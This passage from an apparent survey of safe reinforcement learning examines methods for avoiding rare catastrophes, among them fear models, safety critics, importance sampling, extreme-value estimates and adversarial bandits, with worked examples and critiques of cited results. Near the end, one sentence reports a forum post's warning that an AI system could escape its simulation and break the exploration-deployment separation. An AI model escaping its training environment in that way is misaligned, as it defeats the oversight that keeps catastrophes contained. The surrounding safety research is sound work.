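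The proposed remedy is a second network, the fear model. After each catastrophe the agent puts the last *k* states before it on a danger list and the earlier states of that episode on a safe list. The fear model trains on equal numbers of samples from the two lists, so old catastrophes stay in its training data however rare they become. Its output *F*(*s*′), between 0 and 1, then lowers the value that the DQN learns for any action leading to state *s*′:

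new target = usual target − λ*F*(*s*′)

In Cart-Pole, a fear model with *k* = 5 sometimes detected the danger only when the pole was already certain to fall, so Lipton and colleagues used *k* = 20. On the hill, every learner with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In the Atari games, a lost life counted as a catastrophe. The fear model raised the score in both Asteroids and Seaquest, but it reduced the number of catastrophes only in Asteroids and left their rate about the same in Seaquest. Replaying catastrophes to the DQN more often, without a fear model, brought no improvement. The paper does not state how many separate trainings each curve is based on, and it describes added noise only for the hill.

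The penalty could make the agent too cautious. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy visits danger states with probability at most ε, an accurate fear model lowers average reward by at most λε. On the hill, λ was 40, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 2.5%. It is uninformative for the delivery robot if the ledge is its best route, because every step there is next to the drop.

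With equal sampling, a well-trained fear model outputs one half for any cell that makes up the same share of both lists, whether the robot falls there on one visit in ten or one in ten thousand. The output reflects that an accident happened there but not how often, and the robot needs that frequency to choose between its two routes.

### Overestimating the danger on purpose

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a network to overestimate the probability of failure after each action. This safety critic needs only a signal that a failure has occurred. Its training raises the estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and checks the critic's estimate. If the estimate is above a threshold, the agent draws again,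 up to 100 times, and if no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

The method also limits how much the policy may change in one update. With high probability, the chance of failure per episode under the new policy is then at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γε_C/(1 − γ)²

Here χ is the designer's limit, ζ is the sampling error, Δ is the size of the critic's overestimate, and δ is the largest permitted change in the policy. The symbol ε_C measures how much the new policy's choices could raise or lower the risk in the worst state. A large enough overestimate cancels the last term and brings the bound down to χ.

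That is hard to achieve with ordinary settings. Nobody can compute ε_C before the update, so the proof uses its largest possible value, 2. With γ = 0.99 and, for illustration, δ = 0.01, the last term is about 2,800. The critic's outputs are at most 1, so Δ is at most 2 and can cancel only 200 of this. The permitted change δ would have to be about 200 times smaller for the formula to give a meaningful bound on a probability. Another theorem lets χ shrink over time and bounds the total number of failures after *T* steps by a multiple of √*T*.

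Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones on five simulated tasks, including a robot arm that must push a block without toppling it and a four-legged robot that must walk without falling. They trained each method four times with a limit of 3% failures per episode. Their method's failure rate was up to 50% lower, and its task rewards were similar or better. Two of the earlier methods, a constrained policy method and a critic built from several networks, also came close to zero failures eventually, but took longer.

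Even with the limit at zero, the agents failed quite often at first because the critic had learned little. The average dropped below the limit after about 500 episodes. The researchers say that a learner that receives only a failure signal has to fail a few times. Their task descriptions include no random disturbances, so most of these failures probably came from the agents' poor choices rather than chance.

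The upward bias would do little to prevent a slip on the ledge, because it is strongest for actions that the policy is likely to choose but that are rare in the data. When the robot has already stepped forward thousands of times, that action is common in both the policy and the data, so the two parts of the training rule cancel out.

Ganai, Gong and colleagues designed another learned estimate for random environments, where a state's safety is a matter of probability rather than yes or no. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, they train a network to estimate φ(*s*), the probability of reaching an unsafe state from state *s*. For the safest policy, φ is the minimum reachable risk that a shield computes from a known model, but here the learner estimates it from experience. The agent then puts more weight on reward where φ is low and more on avoiding harm where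 it is high. To make the learning converge, the algorithm multiplies the risk by a factor just below 1 for each step between the agent and the accident. With a factor of 0.99, a certain accident 100 steps ahead counts as a 37% risk.

Ganai and colleagues compared their method with eight others in simulated driving, flying and running tasks where the environment, the policy or both were random. Their method had no violations in one running task. In a task with moving obstacles, another method earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. A standard method with its cost limit set to zero had few violations but earned almost no reward. Ganai and colleagues don't give the number of training runs in the main text, and they leave limiting violations during training to future work.

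### Restarting where the policy does badly

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents RARE, a method that alternates between training and evaluation. During training, RARE saves states that are new to it or whose value it predicted badly. At each evaluation, it runs the current policy many times from every saved state to estimate, for instance, the probability of reaching the goal safely. It then estimates the regret in each state as the gap between the best result it has ever recorded nearby and the current one. When training resumes, RARE either starts more episodes in high-regret states or replays such episodes more often.

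Regret is more useful than the failure rate alone because chance makes some failures unavoidable. On one test map, leaving a narrow alley was risky even for a good driver. A version without the regret estimate kept practising there after it had little left to gain, and it performed worse overall.

In the main test, a car on a grid had to reach a goal line without hitting a wall. Each attempt to accelerate or brake had a 50% chance of failing on one map and a 25% chance on two others. On the map that Gros and colleagues use as their main illustration, the policy trained with RARE reached the goal with probability 0.74, compared with 0.5 for a DQN and 0.65 for Go-Explore, an earlier method that restarts from rarely visited states. On the easiest map, RARE had no clear advantage. In a second game with randomly moving obstacles, the DQN never found the goal.

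The paper reports "multiple" training runs without saying how many, and its averages exclude those that never reached the goal. It also measures only the finished policies. RARE deliberately causes crashes during training, so it should be trained in a simulator, and its evaluations are too imprecise for rare events. They allow an error of 0.05 in each probability, which is 50 times the delivery robot's risk of a fall. By a standard inequality, that precision requires about 740 evaluation runs per state, and reducing the error to 0.001 would require about 1.8 million.

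The maps differed in both noise level and walls, so the results don't show the effect of noise alone. Of the experiments in this section, only the Atari test with sticky actions changed the noise while keeping the task the same. The grid trials of Safe Stochastic Explorer described earlier kept the noise fixed.

### Defending a simulated network

*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, June 2026) reports both the worst results and the frequency of catastrophes for 15 methods. It uses CAGE Challenge 4, a simulated company network that five cooperating agents defend for 500 steps against a scripted attacker that picks its targets at random. The agents see only part of what is happening. They can monitor the network, remove malicious programs, block traffic or restore a computer, which temporarily takes it out of service.

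Silva set three limits per episode: 50 restorations, 20 firewall changes and 10 restorations without any visible alert. Silva counts an episode as catastrophic if the average alert level exceeds 8, which serves as a proxy for an attack that has taken over many computers. The tail score is the average return over the worst 10% of episodes (CVaR at the 10% level).

The learners differ mainly in how they share and process information. IA2C and IPPO train each agent separately, while MAPPO trains them with a shared estimate of how well the team is doing. GraphSAGE and GAT are neural networks that use the computer network's layout. C-MAPPO-GAT adds a growing penalty for exceeding the limits and a rule that blocks actions that count toward a limit once that limit is reached. ACD³-GAT adds further safety components, including a filter that predicts how an attack will spread after each action.

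| Method | Episodes (trainings) | Mean return | Tail score | Catastrophic episodes | Episodes over the restoration limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 140 (3) | −6,792 | −8,984 | 0% | 0% |
| Random actions | 140 (3) | −5,149 | −6,737 | 10.7% | 100% |
| Simple alert rules | 140 (3) | −8,124 | −10,456 | 0% | 100% |
| IA2C | 100 (1) | −4,948 | −6,691 | 7.0% | 100% |
| IPPO | 600 (3) | −4,254 | −6,299 | 1.2% | 100% |
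| IPPO, action type and target chosen separately | 100 (1) | −5,378 | −7,428 | 12.0% | 100% |
| IPPO with a memory of the opponent | 100 (1) | −4,648 | −7,015 | 0% | 100% |
| MAPPO, plain network | 200 (1) | −3,937 | −6,226 | 1.5% | 100% |
| MAPPO with GraphSAGE | 100 (1) | −4,387 | −6,108 | 1.0% | 100% |
| MAPPO-GAT | 600 (3) | −3,979 | −5,864 | 3.5% | 100% |
| CVaR-MAPPO | 100 (1) | −5,131 | −6,509 | 9.0% | 100% |
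| C-MAPPO-GAT | 600 (3) | −6,992 | −9,694 | 0% | 0.3% |
| ACD³-GAT | 600 (3) | −8,144 | −11,074 | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| ACD³-GAT, two short checks with identical results | 30 each (1) | −7,901 | −10,460 | 0% | 10.0% |

(For the first three rows, which involve no learning, the number in brackets counts random seeds.)

MAPPO-GAT had the best tail score, but 21 of its 600 episodes were catastrophic. C-MAPPO-GAT had no catastrophic episodes but one of the worst tail scores. The two measures rank the methods differently because the return adds up everything that goes wrong in an episode, while a catastrophe depends only on the alert level. Choosing by tail score alone would select MAPPO-GAT, which also broke the restoration limit in every episode, averaging 355 restorations against the 50 allowed.

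C-MAPPO-GAT cut restorations to 15.5 per episode, and Silva concludes that explicit limits are the most reliable way to reduce operational harm. But a defender that does nothing uses no restorations, and it also had no catastrophes and a better mean return and tail score. C-MAPPO-GAT did not beat it on any reported metric. The alert level is also a doubtful measure of catastrophe if it stays low while an attacker in the network is unopposed.

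Training on bad outcomes did not protect against them here. CVaR-MAPPO learns only from the worst tenth of each batch of episodes, yet its tail score was worse than MAPPO-GAT's and 9% of its episodes were catastrophic. Silva suggests that 100 episodes were too few to include a variety of bad cases. ACD³-GAT has a similar component, but the printed formula subtracts it instead of adding it. In a batch of eight episodes, this lowers the weight of the worst episode's reward signal from 1 to 0.9, although the aim was to raise it. If the program follows the formula, the subtraction may have contributed to ACD³-GAT's poor tail score.

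Two more training runs of 300 episodes each gave the same ranking. MAPPO-GAT had a tail score of −5,848 with 6.3% catastrophic episodes, C-MAPPO-GAT had −9,594 with none, and ACD³-GAT had −11,082 with 0.2%. C-MAPPO-GAT also had no catastrophic episodes and stayed within the restoration limit in 120 episodes on unfamiliar network layouts. When the attacker could learn, MAPPO-GAT's return fell by up to 1,147 points, compared with 476 for C-MAPPO-GAT and 541 for ACD³-GAT. That last test used only one trained policy per method.

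### When the count is zero

A zero in the table is stronger evidence of a low catastrophe rate when it comes from more episodes. By the 3/*n* rule, the upper bound on the rate is 0.5% after 600 episodes without a catastrophe, 3% after 100, and about 10% after 30. IPPO with a memory of the opponent had no catastrophes in 100 episodes, but ordinary IPPO, at its rate of 1.2%, would also have none in 100 episodes about 30% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the memory helps. The evidence that C-MAPPO-GAT has a lower rate than MAPPO-GAT is much stronger. If C-MAPPO-GAT's true rate were MAPPO-GAT's 3.5% and its episodes were independent, the chance of no catastrophes in 600 episodes would be less than one in a billion.

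Episodes from the same training run are not fully independent, however, because they share one network and its history. C-MAPPO-GAT's 1,200 clean episodes come from five training runs. An engineer who wants to know how often training produces a dangerous policy therefore has a sample of five, and five good results are compatible with a dangerous policy in up to 45% of runs.

Observing no failures can thus rule out common failures but not rare ones. The delivery robot on the ledge, which falls on one trip in 1,000, would complete 600 trips without a fall 55% of the time. Comparing two methods at such low failure rates takes even more data than putting an upper bound on the failure rate of one. A researcher would need roughly 47,000 episodes with each method to show reliably that a new method halves a failure rate of 0.1%, but only about 1,500 with each if the rate is 3%.

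A clean training record can be a handicap for a learner that depends on its own failures. In the first section, 37% of robots finished 1,000 training trips without a fall. A fear model in one of those robots would have an empty danger list, and a safety critic would never have received a failure signal. Bharadhwaj and colleagues let designers add data recorded elsewhere before training starts, which would help if the data included a fall.

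## Simulator experiments that make rare events common

When a robot's training data contains no falls, an engineer can generate some in a simulator by making the robot slip on every second step instead of one step in ten thousand. A robot that learned from this data without correction would greatly overestimate the danger of walking near a ledge. Importance sampling corrects the error by giving each slip less weight during learning, to offset how much more often slips occur in the simulator than in reality.

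### How the correction works

Suppose an outcome *x* has true probability *p*(*x*), but the simulator produces it with probability *q*(*x*). The learner multiplies the result *h*(*x*), such as a return, by the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). The weighted results then have the right average:

Σ *q*(*x*) · [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] · *h*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*x*) *h*(*x*)

This method works only if the simulator can produce every outcome that can really happen. In the master's thesis *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank (2009) calculates that without the method, estimating a probability *z* to within 10% with 95% confidence takes about 384/*z* trials. A probability of one in 1,000 would take 384,000 trials, and one in a million would take 384 million.

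Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, an earlier paper with the same title, apply the idea to an MDP whose next state comes from one of two sources:

*p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = (1 − ε) *f*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) + ε *g*(*s*′ | *s*)

Here *f* describes normal conditions and *g* describes rare events, such as a gust that rolls a robot over. The two lead to separate sets of states, so the learner can always tell which has occurred. The simulator leaves *f* and *g* alone but raises the rare-event probability from ε to a higher value ε̂. The weights are then

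- ε/ε̂ after a rare event
- (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) after a normal transition

With ε = 0.001 and ε̂ = 0.5, a rare event has a weight of 0.002 and a normal transition has a weight of 1.998. Each happens half the time, so the average weight is 1.

In the delivery robot example, each transition is a whole trip along the ledge. A trip scores 10 points without a fall and −990 with one, and its true expected return is 9. The table shows three ways to simulate the trip.

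| Simulated trips that end in a fall | Weighted score of a fall | Weighted score of a clean trip | Typical error after 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the true rate) | −990 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 9% | −11 | 11 | 0.2 |
| 50% | −2 | 20 | 0.35 |

At the true rate, the typical error is as large as the difference between the short route's 9 points and the long route's 8. At 9%, about 40 simulated trips would give the same accuracy as 1,000 ordinary ones. Raising the rate to 50% makes the estimate less accurate than at 9%, because fewer clean trips have to represent nearly all real trips. The problem grows when weights multiply over several steps. If the simulated robot has an even chance of slipping at each of ten steps, it completes a clean trip only once in 1,024 attempts, and that trip gets a weight of about 1,023.

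### An algorithm that finds the sampling rate

In theory, the best simulator draws each outcome in proportion to its true probability times the size of its contribution to the answer. Nobody can set this up in advance, because it requires the answer. Frank and colleagues therefore estimate both at once, with an algorithm called REASA. It starts with ε̂ = 0.5 in every state and repeats four steps:

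1. Simulate one transition from state *s* to *s*′ at the current rate ε̂(*s*), and compute its weight *w*.
2. Move the value estimate *V*(*s*) a little towards *w* · (reward + γ*V*(*s*′)).
3. After a rare event, update *T*(*s*), the running average of ε · (reward + γ*V*(*s*′)). After a normal transition, update *U*(*s*), the same average with 1 − ε in place of ε.
4. Set ε̂(*s*) to |*T*(*s*)|/(|*T*(*s*)| + |*U*(*s*)|), but never quite to 0 or 1.

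For the trip along the ledge, *T* is 0.001 × (−990) = −0.99 and *U* is 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. The new rate is 0.99/10.98, or about 9%, as the middle row of the table shows.

The researchers prove that the value estimates converge to the true values with probability 1, under standard conditions on the learning rates and the structure of the MDP. They also prove that a second version, for problems with too many states to list, converges to the same estimates as ordinary temporal-difference (TD) learning, which updates values after each step. Neither theorem establishes how fast the estimates converge.

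In their first test, small random MDPs had a rare transition with probability 0.001 and an average reward of 10,000. The researchers gave TD learning 2,300 transitions for every one that REASA received, enough for a 90% chance of seeing the rare event at least once. REASA was still more accurate on average over 70 runs. It did about as well as an older algorithm that must know every transition probability and be able to change them all.

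The larger test used a telecommunications network linking ten cities with nine cables. The network had no spare routes, so any broken cable cut some cities off and brought a large penalty. Each cable failed with probability 1/1,460 per day, about once in four years, and stayed down for 12 hours on average. A fixed rule added capacity to a cable whenever its use reached 90%, and the task was to estimate that rule's value over ten simulated years. REASA settled on a 15.5% chance of a failure somewhere in the network each day, so each cable broke about every 54 days. Its estimate converged quickly, while TD learning's estimate varied widely and took much longer to reach the same value. Fast convergence mattered because the simulator had to route all the traffic again for every simulated day.

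REASA had evaluated a policy that someone else had written. When Frank used it to help an agent design the ten-city network, the agent did no better than one trained with SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, with cables failing at their natural rate. Both agents began by building far too many cables and later removed the surplus. A broken cable does no harm in a network with many spare routes, so for most of the training there was no significant rare event to sample. An event's importance depends on the current policy, which keeps changing as the agent learns.

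### What the engineer has to know

In this model, the chance of a rare event depends on the state but not on the action. This assumption fits a cable that fails regardless of what the planner does that day, but it fits the ledge less well because a robot that stands still does not slip. The agent's choices still affect which states it visits and how much damage an event can do there.

A stronger requirement is that the engineer know the true probability ε, which appears in both weights. The simulator can measure how many points a fall loses, but the engineer has to supply its probability. If the engineer enters 0.001 and the true value is 0.003, the algorithm's estimate for the short route converges to 9 points instead of 7, and more simulation only brings it closer to 9. The robot then takes the ledge even though the long route is better, at 8 points. Frank and colleagues say that an algorithm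 could learn ε from data but expect this to be difficult in practice.

The paper puts the chance of at least one failure in the nine-cable network at 0.00896 per day, but nine independent cables, each with a 1/1,460 chance of failing per day, give about 0.0062. A learner using the printed figure would overweight failures by about 45%. The error is probably in the text rather than the program, because REASA's estimate matched the one eventually reached by TD learning, which does not use the figure.

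### Learning which conditions to simulate

*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) removes the need to identify the important events in advance. It uses a simulator with adjustable settings, such as wind speed or friction, that vary randomly in the real world. An engineer may know that a tornado makes a helicopter unstable, but not whether tornadoes matter for choosing a policy or which settings would produce one.

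OFFER alternates between improving the policy and changing the simulator's settings. To improve the policy, it weights each simulated trajectory by its true probability divided by its simulated probability. It changes the settings so that the policy updates vary less from one trajectory to the next, which leads the simulator towards conditions that are rare but have a large effect on the return. Disasters produce much larger numbers than ordinary episodes, so OFFER also adjusts the size of the update separately for each part of the policy.

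Ciosek and Whiteson prove that the policy converges to a local optimum if it stays in a well-behaved region around that optimum and every possible outcome has a nonzero probability in the simulator. Poorly chosen settings can slow learning but not prevent it.

OFFER was tested on mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. In 1% of episodes, the landscape was shifted, which changed when the car should reverse, and all penalties were 1,000 times larger. An ordinary learner improved in normal episodes but made almost no progress overall. OFFER learned to simulate the rare landscape in about 80% of episodes, or about 90% when the agent could not tell which landscape it was in. These rates are close to the 91% that the theory suggests if episodes are otherwise alike. In that case, the rare landscape accounts for 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 parts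 of the expected penalty and the normal one for 0.99.

Focusing on the rare landscape slowed the agent's progress on the normal one if it could tell the two apart, but otherwise the skills carried over and it soon caught up. OFFER also did better in a version where the rare event required two settings at once, and with a simulated robot arm that occasionally started near a wall. All results are averages over 48 runs.

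OFFER also relaxes the 2008 model's assumption about transitions by letting them depend on the agent's action. However, the engineer must still know how often each wind speed occurs outside the simulator to compute the weights.

### Learners that ignore their successes

OFFER and REASA both optimize the average return. A learner that optimizes CVaR instead usually runs a batch of episodes and learns only from the worst fraction α of them. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) show in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that such a learner can miss a good strategy even while using it regularly, a problem they call "blindness to success".

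In one example, an agent in a maze can take a short or a long path to a goal worth 16 points. It loses one point per step, up to 32 points. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short path imposes a random penalty averaging 32 points. The penalty averages only 6.4 points across all crossings, so the short path has the better average return. But in the worst 5% of crossings it averages about 76 points, so the long path has the better CVaR at 5%.

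A standard CVaR learner took the long path in up to half of its episodes, but it never used those episodes because none was among the worst 5%. In most batches, the agent in the worst episodes wandered around without reaching the guard or the goal and scored −32. The learner weights each episode by the difference between its return and the cutoff for the worst 5%. When all the worst episodes score the same, every difference is zero and the policy stops changing.

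Larger batches do not help. Suppose that 25% of a policy's episodes share the lowest possible return and the learner studies only the worst 5% of each batch of 400. Those episodes will all have the same return, and give the learner nothing to improve on, unless the batch contains fewer than about 20 lowest-scoring episodes. The expected number is 100. Greenberg and colleagues show that the chance of getting such a batch in *n* updates is at most *n*e^(−2*N*(β − α)²), where *N* is the batch size, β is the share of lowest-scoring episodes and α is the share studied. In this example, the chance is below one in ten million over a million updates, and it shrinks further as batches grow.

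Their remedy, CeSoR, combines two changes:

- **A gradual start.** The learner first uses all episodes and narrows its attention to the worst α over the first 80% of training.
- **Harder conditions.** A sampler looks at which conditions led to the worst returns, such as a guard with a high fee, and makes them more common in the next batch. Importance weights correct for this. A fifth of each batch still comes from the original conditions, in case the dangers change as the policy does.

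In the maze, the learner needed both the sampler and the gradual start to learn the long path. With the sampler alone, it still overlooked that path. With the gradual start alone, it noticed the long path but preferred the short one, because early in training it was not yet averse to risk.

In a driving test with a rarer event, the agent had to follow another car closely for 30 seconds without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the leading car chose a random manoeuvre, which was an emergency stop with probability 0.002, so about 4% of episodes contained one. The goal was to optimise CVaR at the 1% level. CeSoR improved CVaR by 28% compared with the baselines by keeping a larger distance and using the accelerator and brake less. It also avoided the rare accidents that occurred with a learner trained on average return. The standard CVaR learner did worse than the average-return learner, even on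 CVaR.

Importance weights can become extreme, so Greenberg and colleagues limited them to between 1/5 and 5. This keeps training stable but makes the correction inexact. If the simulator draws a case 50 times too often, its weight should be 0.02, but the limit raises it to 0.2, which is ten times too high. For a cautious driver this errs on the side of safety, but the agent optimises for a world with more emergency stops than the real one.

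CeSoR requires partial control of the simulator and a designer who picks the family of conditions to vary. *Return Capping* (2025) argues that the gradual start may leave the learner stuck on the policy with the best average return when that policy is very different from the best CVaR policy. The paper instead counts every return above a cap as equal to the cap, which keeps good episodes in the data without rewarding the agent for gambling on even better ones. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) still lists wasted data and blindness to success as limitations of standard CVaR training.

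### Guessing where the catastrophes are

Sometimes the designer cannot turn up the rate of a known hazard but has some idea which situations are dangerous. *Online Learning 2*, a forum post that develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, models this as a choice among *K* decision rules. Each rule earns a reward between 0 and *b* on an input and causes a catastrophe there with some risk *C*. Its payoff is

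reward − *C*/τ

where the risk tolerance τ is very small. With τ at one in a million, a certain catastrophe costs a million points. During exploration the learner may cause catastrophes, because they are simulated or because human overseers only judge the proposed actions. It then picks one rule for deployment. The model assumes that at least one rule carries no risk on any input.

If the learner draws inputs as they occur in deployment, the number of trials it needs to find a rule within *m* points of the best, with probability 1 − δ, is of the order of

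*K*(*b* + 1/τ)² ln(1/δ)/*m*²

The post's alternative uses a guess about the risk distribution, which describes how likely each input is, given that the rule has caused a catastrophe. The guess may be poor, but it must give every input at least 1/*a* of its correct probability. The learner draws one input from deployment to measure reward and another from the guess to measure risk, applies an importance weight to the penalty, and caps the result at *a*(*b* + *m*). The number of trials becomes

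*K*(*b* + *a*(*b* + *m*))² ln(1/δ)/*m*²

The cap does not affect the choice of rule. A rule within *m* points of the best must have an average penalty below *b* + *m*, because a higher penalty would make its payoff too low. The guess gives every dangerous input at least 1/*a* of the sampling probability it should have, so no weighted penalty can exceed *a* times the average. The cap therefore applies only to rules that are already too dangerous to be chosen.

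Dividing the bounds gives a speed-up of

[(*b* + 1/τ)/(*b* + *a*(*b* + *m*))]²

For *b* = 1, *m* = 0.1, *a* = 100 and τ = 10⁻⁶, the factor is about 81 million. The post states the factor without the square, which would give about 9,000. If *a* is as large as 1/τ, the guess has no benefit.

A commenter objected that it might work as well to test a rule repeatedly on inputs drawn from the guess and reject it if it ever causes a catastrophe. If every input is either safe or catastrophic for a given rule, an unsafe rule has at least a 1 in *a* chance of failing on each draw. About 3*a* draws, or 300 in the example, would then expose it with 95% probability. This number grows in proportion to *a*, while the post's bound grows with *a*².

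The reply conceded that the square was almost certainly unnecessary, and added that ordinary testing, without the guess, would take a number of trials that depends on 1/τ. If both methods scale without the square, the speed-up in the example is closer to 1/(*a*τ) = 10,000, and most of the 81 million comes from loose bounds. The reply also pointed out that the capped method can trade a small risk against reward, which the simple test cannot do. For a designer who wants no catastrophes at all, the commenter's test looks better.

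Either way, the method depends on the guess. The post acknowledges that it would be very difficult to find a guess that covers every catastrophe for every rule, and that the distribution of inputs in deployment may be unknown. It also warns that the separation between exploration and deployment would fail if an AI system could escape its simulation.

### Extrapolating from milder losses

Extreme value theory can estimate rare losses without simulating more of them, by fitting a curve to moderately bad outcomes and extending it to worse ones. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) uses this method to train neural networks for CVaR over the worst 0.1% of cases. With 10,000 simulated losses, a direct estimate would use only the worst ten, while a curve fitted to everything above the 95th percentile would use 500.

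The method picks a threshold *u* and models the losses above it with a generalised Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding the threshold by more than *y* is

(1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ sets how slowly the tail dies away. If *r* is the share of losses above the threshold divided by the share that CVaR covers, then

CVaR ≈ *u* + [σ/(1 − ξ)] · [1 + (*r*^ξ − 1)/ξ]

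Suppose that 5% of losses exceed *u* = 10 and that σ = 5 and ξ = 0.2. Then *r* is 0.05/0.001 = 50, and the worst 0.1% of losses average about 53. With ξ = 0.3 they would average about 70, so a small error in the shape parameter ξ greatly changes the average this far into the tail.

An earlier version of the method changed the policy's parameters one at a time to see how the estimate responded, which is impractical for a neural network. Pérez Mendoza and Godin instead differentiate the formula directly. If no threshold gives an acceptable fit, the program uses the ordinary estimate.

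Their main test was hedging, in which a trader who has sold an option buys and sells the underlying asset to limit possible losses. The asset started at 100, and the option paid out if the price ended above 140 after 63 trading days. Large upward jumps occurred in about one run in 40. Two networks had the same design and training data and differed only in how they estimated CVaR. The researchers tested both on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 paths from the 0.1% with the largest option payouts.

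| Hedging loss | Direct estimate | Extreme-value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paths, mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary paths, maximum | 50.09 | 48.80 |
| Extreme paths, mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme paths, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme paths, maximum | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The 7.46-point improvement on the extreme 0.1% of paths hardly affects the overall average, because it comes to less than 0.01 point per path when spread across all paths. The researchers caution that the result does not show an equal reduction in overall risk. They found the same pattern with training sets of 50,000 to 400,000 paths.

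However, the figures for the direct estimate are hard to reconcile. About 100 of the 100,000 ordinary paths should belong to the extreme group, and about five of those should have losses above 49.22. The largest loss would then be as low as 50.09 only about 1% of the time. In a separate comparison over four training runs, the extreme-value method improved faster at first, but after about 20 of the 50 rounds the two methods had similar CVaR on validation data.

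The proof that the estimate converges to the true CVaR assumes that losses above the threshold follow the fitted distribution exactly. Pérez Mendoza and Godin note that passing a goodness-of-fit test does not establish that they do. The test can check only the losses in the sample.

A delivery robot could easily violate that assumption. Suppose its simulator includes delays but not slips, and delays above the threshold exceed it by one point on average, with the excesses following a curve of shape zero. The fitted curve may match the delays perfectly and still give a loss 1,000 points beyond the threshold a probability of e^(−1,000). The real robot, however, falls on one trip in 1,000. Importance sampling cannot make up for the missing slips either, because REASA has no slip rate to raise, OFFER and CeSoR have no setting that produces a fall, and no finite *a* exists for a guess that leaves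 out falls.

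## Training against an adversary

The methods in the previous section need someone to specify which conditions might matter. An adversary can search for them instead. The delivery robot slips by chance on one step in 10,000 beside the drop. Someone who wants the robot to fall, and who can push it once per trip, will push it when it reaches the drop. An outcome that occurs by chance once in a million trips can happen on the first trip if an adversary can choose it.

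### Why predictable choices fail

Suppose a robot chooses between two corridors on every trip, and an opponent blocks one before the robot arrives. The robot loses a point whenever it picks the blocked corridor. If its rule for choosing is deterministic, an opponent who knows the rule can predict each choice and block that corridor. A more complicated deterministic rule, such as switching after each blocked trip, does not help, because the opponent can simulate that too.

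After 1,000 trips the robot has lost 1,000 points. But the opponent blocked only one of the two corridors on each trip, so at least one corridor was open on 500 or more trips. A robot that had always used that corridor would have lost at most 500 points, so the regret is at least 500.

Researchers call repeated choices of this kind bandit problems, after slot machines. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, show that for any deterministic learner, some sequence of losses causes a regret of at least *n*/2 over *n* rounds. Regret can be higher with more options. In Chi's (2023) version in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, the opponent gives a reward of 0 to the option the learner picks and 1 to all the others. With *K* options, the regret is then at least (*K* − 1)*n*/*K*, or 0.9*n* for ten options.

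Tossing a coin makes the robot unpredictable, but that is not enough. If the opponent always blocks the left corridor, the coin-tossing robot loses about 500 points in 1,000 trips, while a robot that always goes right loses none. The learner has to find out which option is better without becoming predictable. An algorithm called Exp3 does this in three steps:

1. Draw an option at random, using the current probability *p*ᵢ of each option *i*.
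2. Divide the observed loss by the probability of the chosen option, and add the result to that option's running total *L*ᵢ. This is importance sampling again, and it makes up for the learner seeing less of the options it rarely picks.
3. Make each option's new probability proportional to e^(−η*L*ᵢ), where η sets the speed of learning.

With the right η, the expected regret is at most √(2*nK* ln *K*) if the opponent fixes all the blocks in advance. For two corridors this gives:

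| Trips | Worst-case regret of a deterministic rule (at least) | Expected regret of Exp3 (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 53 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 167 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 1,665 |

No learner can do much better, since Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi also prove a lower bound of √(*nK*)/20.

An opponent who reacts to the robot's earlier choices is harder to analyse. A variant of Exp3 for this case keeps the probability of choosing each corridor above a minimum. With 95% probability, its regret over a million trips is at most about 14,000. The meaning of regret is less clear here, because it compares the robot with one that always used the same corridor and met the same blocks. A reactive opponent would have noticed that habit and blocked the corridor.

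These results all concern losses that the robot survives. If the opponent destroys any robot that enters the wrong corridor, a robot that picks its corridor by coin toss has a 1 in 1,024 chance of completing ten trips.

### What one opponent leaves out

Like the robot with a fixed routine, a learner that always practises against the same opponent has a gap in its data. In a game without chance, a deterministic learner and a deterministic opponent play the same match every time. If the opponent has three possible moves at each of ten turns, it could play 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, but the learner sees only one. Exploration varies the learner's moves, but it cannot show what follows a move this opponent never makes, so a robot trained only around carts that keep to the right will have no data on a cart that swerves left.

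### Learning with catastrophes as a game

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a general model of training against failures that must never happen. The agent acts in a series of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript of the agent's observations and actions, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, an oracle, such as a quality analyst, can label any transcript, real or invented, as catastrophic or not. The oracle should label a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that people have a right to expect it to cope.

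The agent cannot consult the oracle during a real episode, and a single real catastrophe counts as complete failure. Since the oracle can judge invented transcripts, training can start before the agent acts in the real world. The aim is to earn as much reward as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

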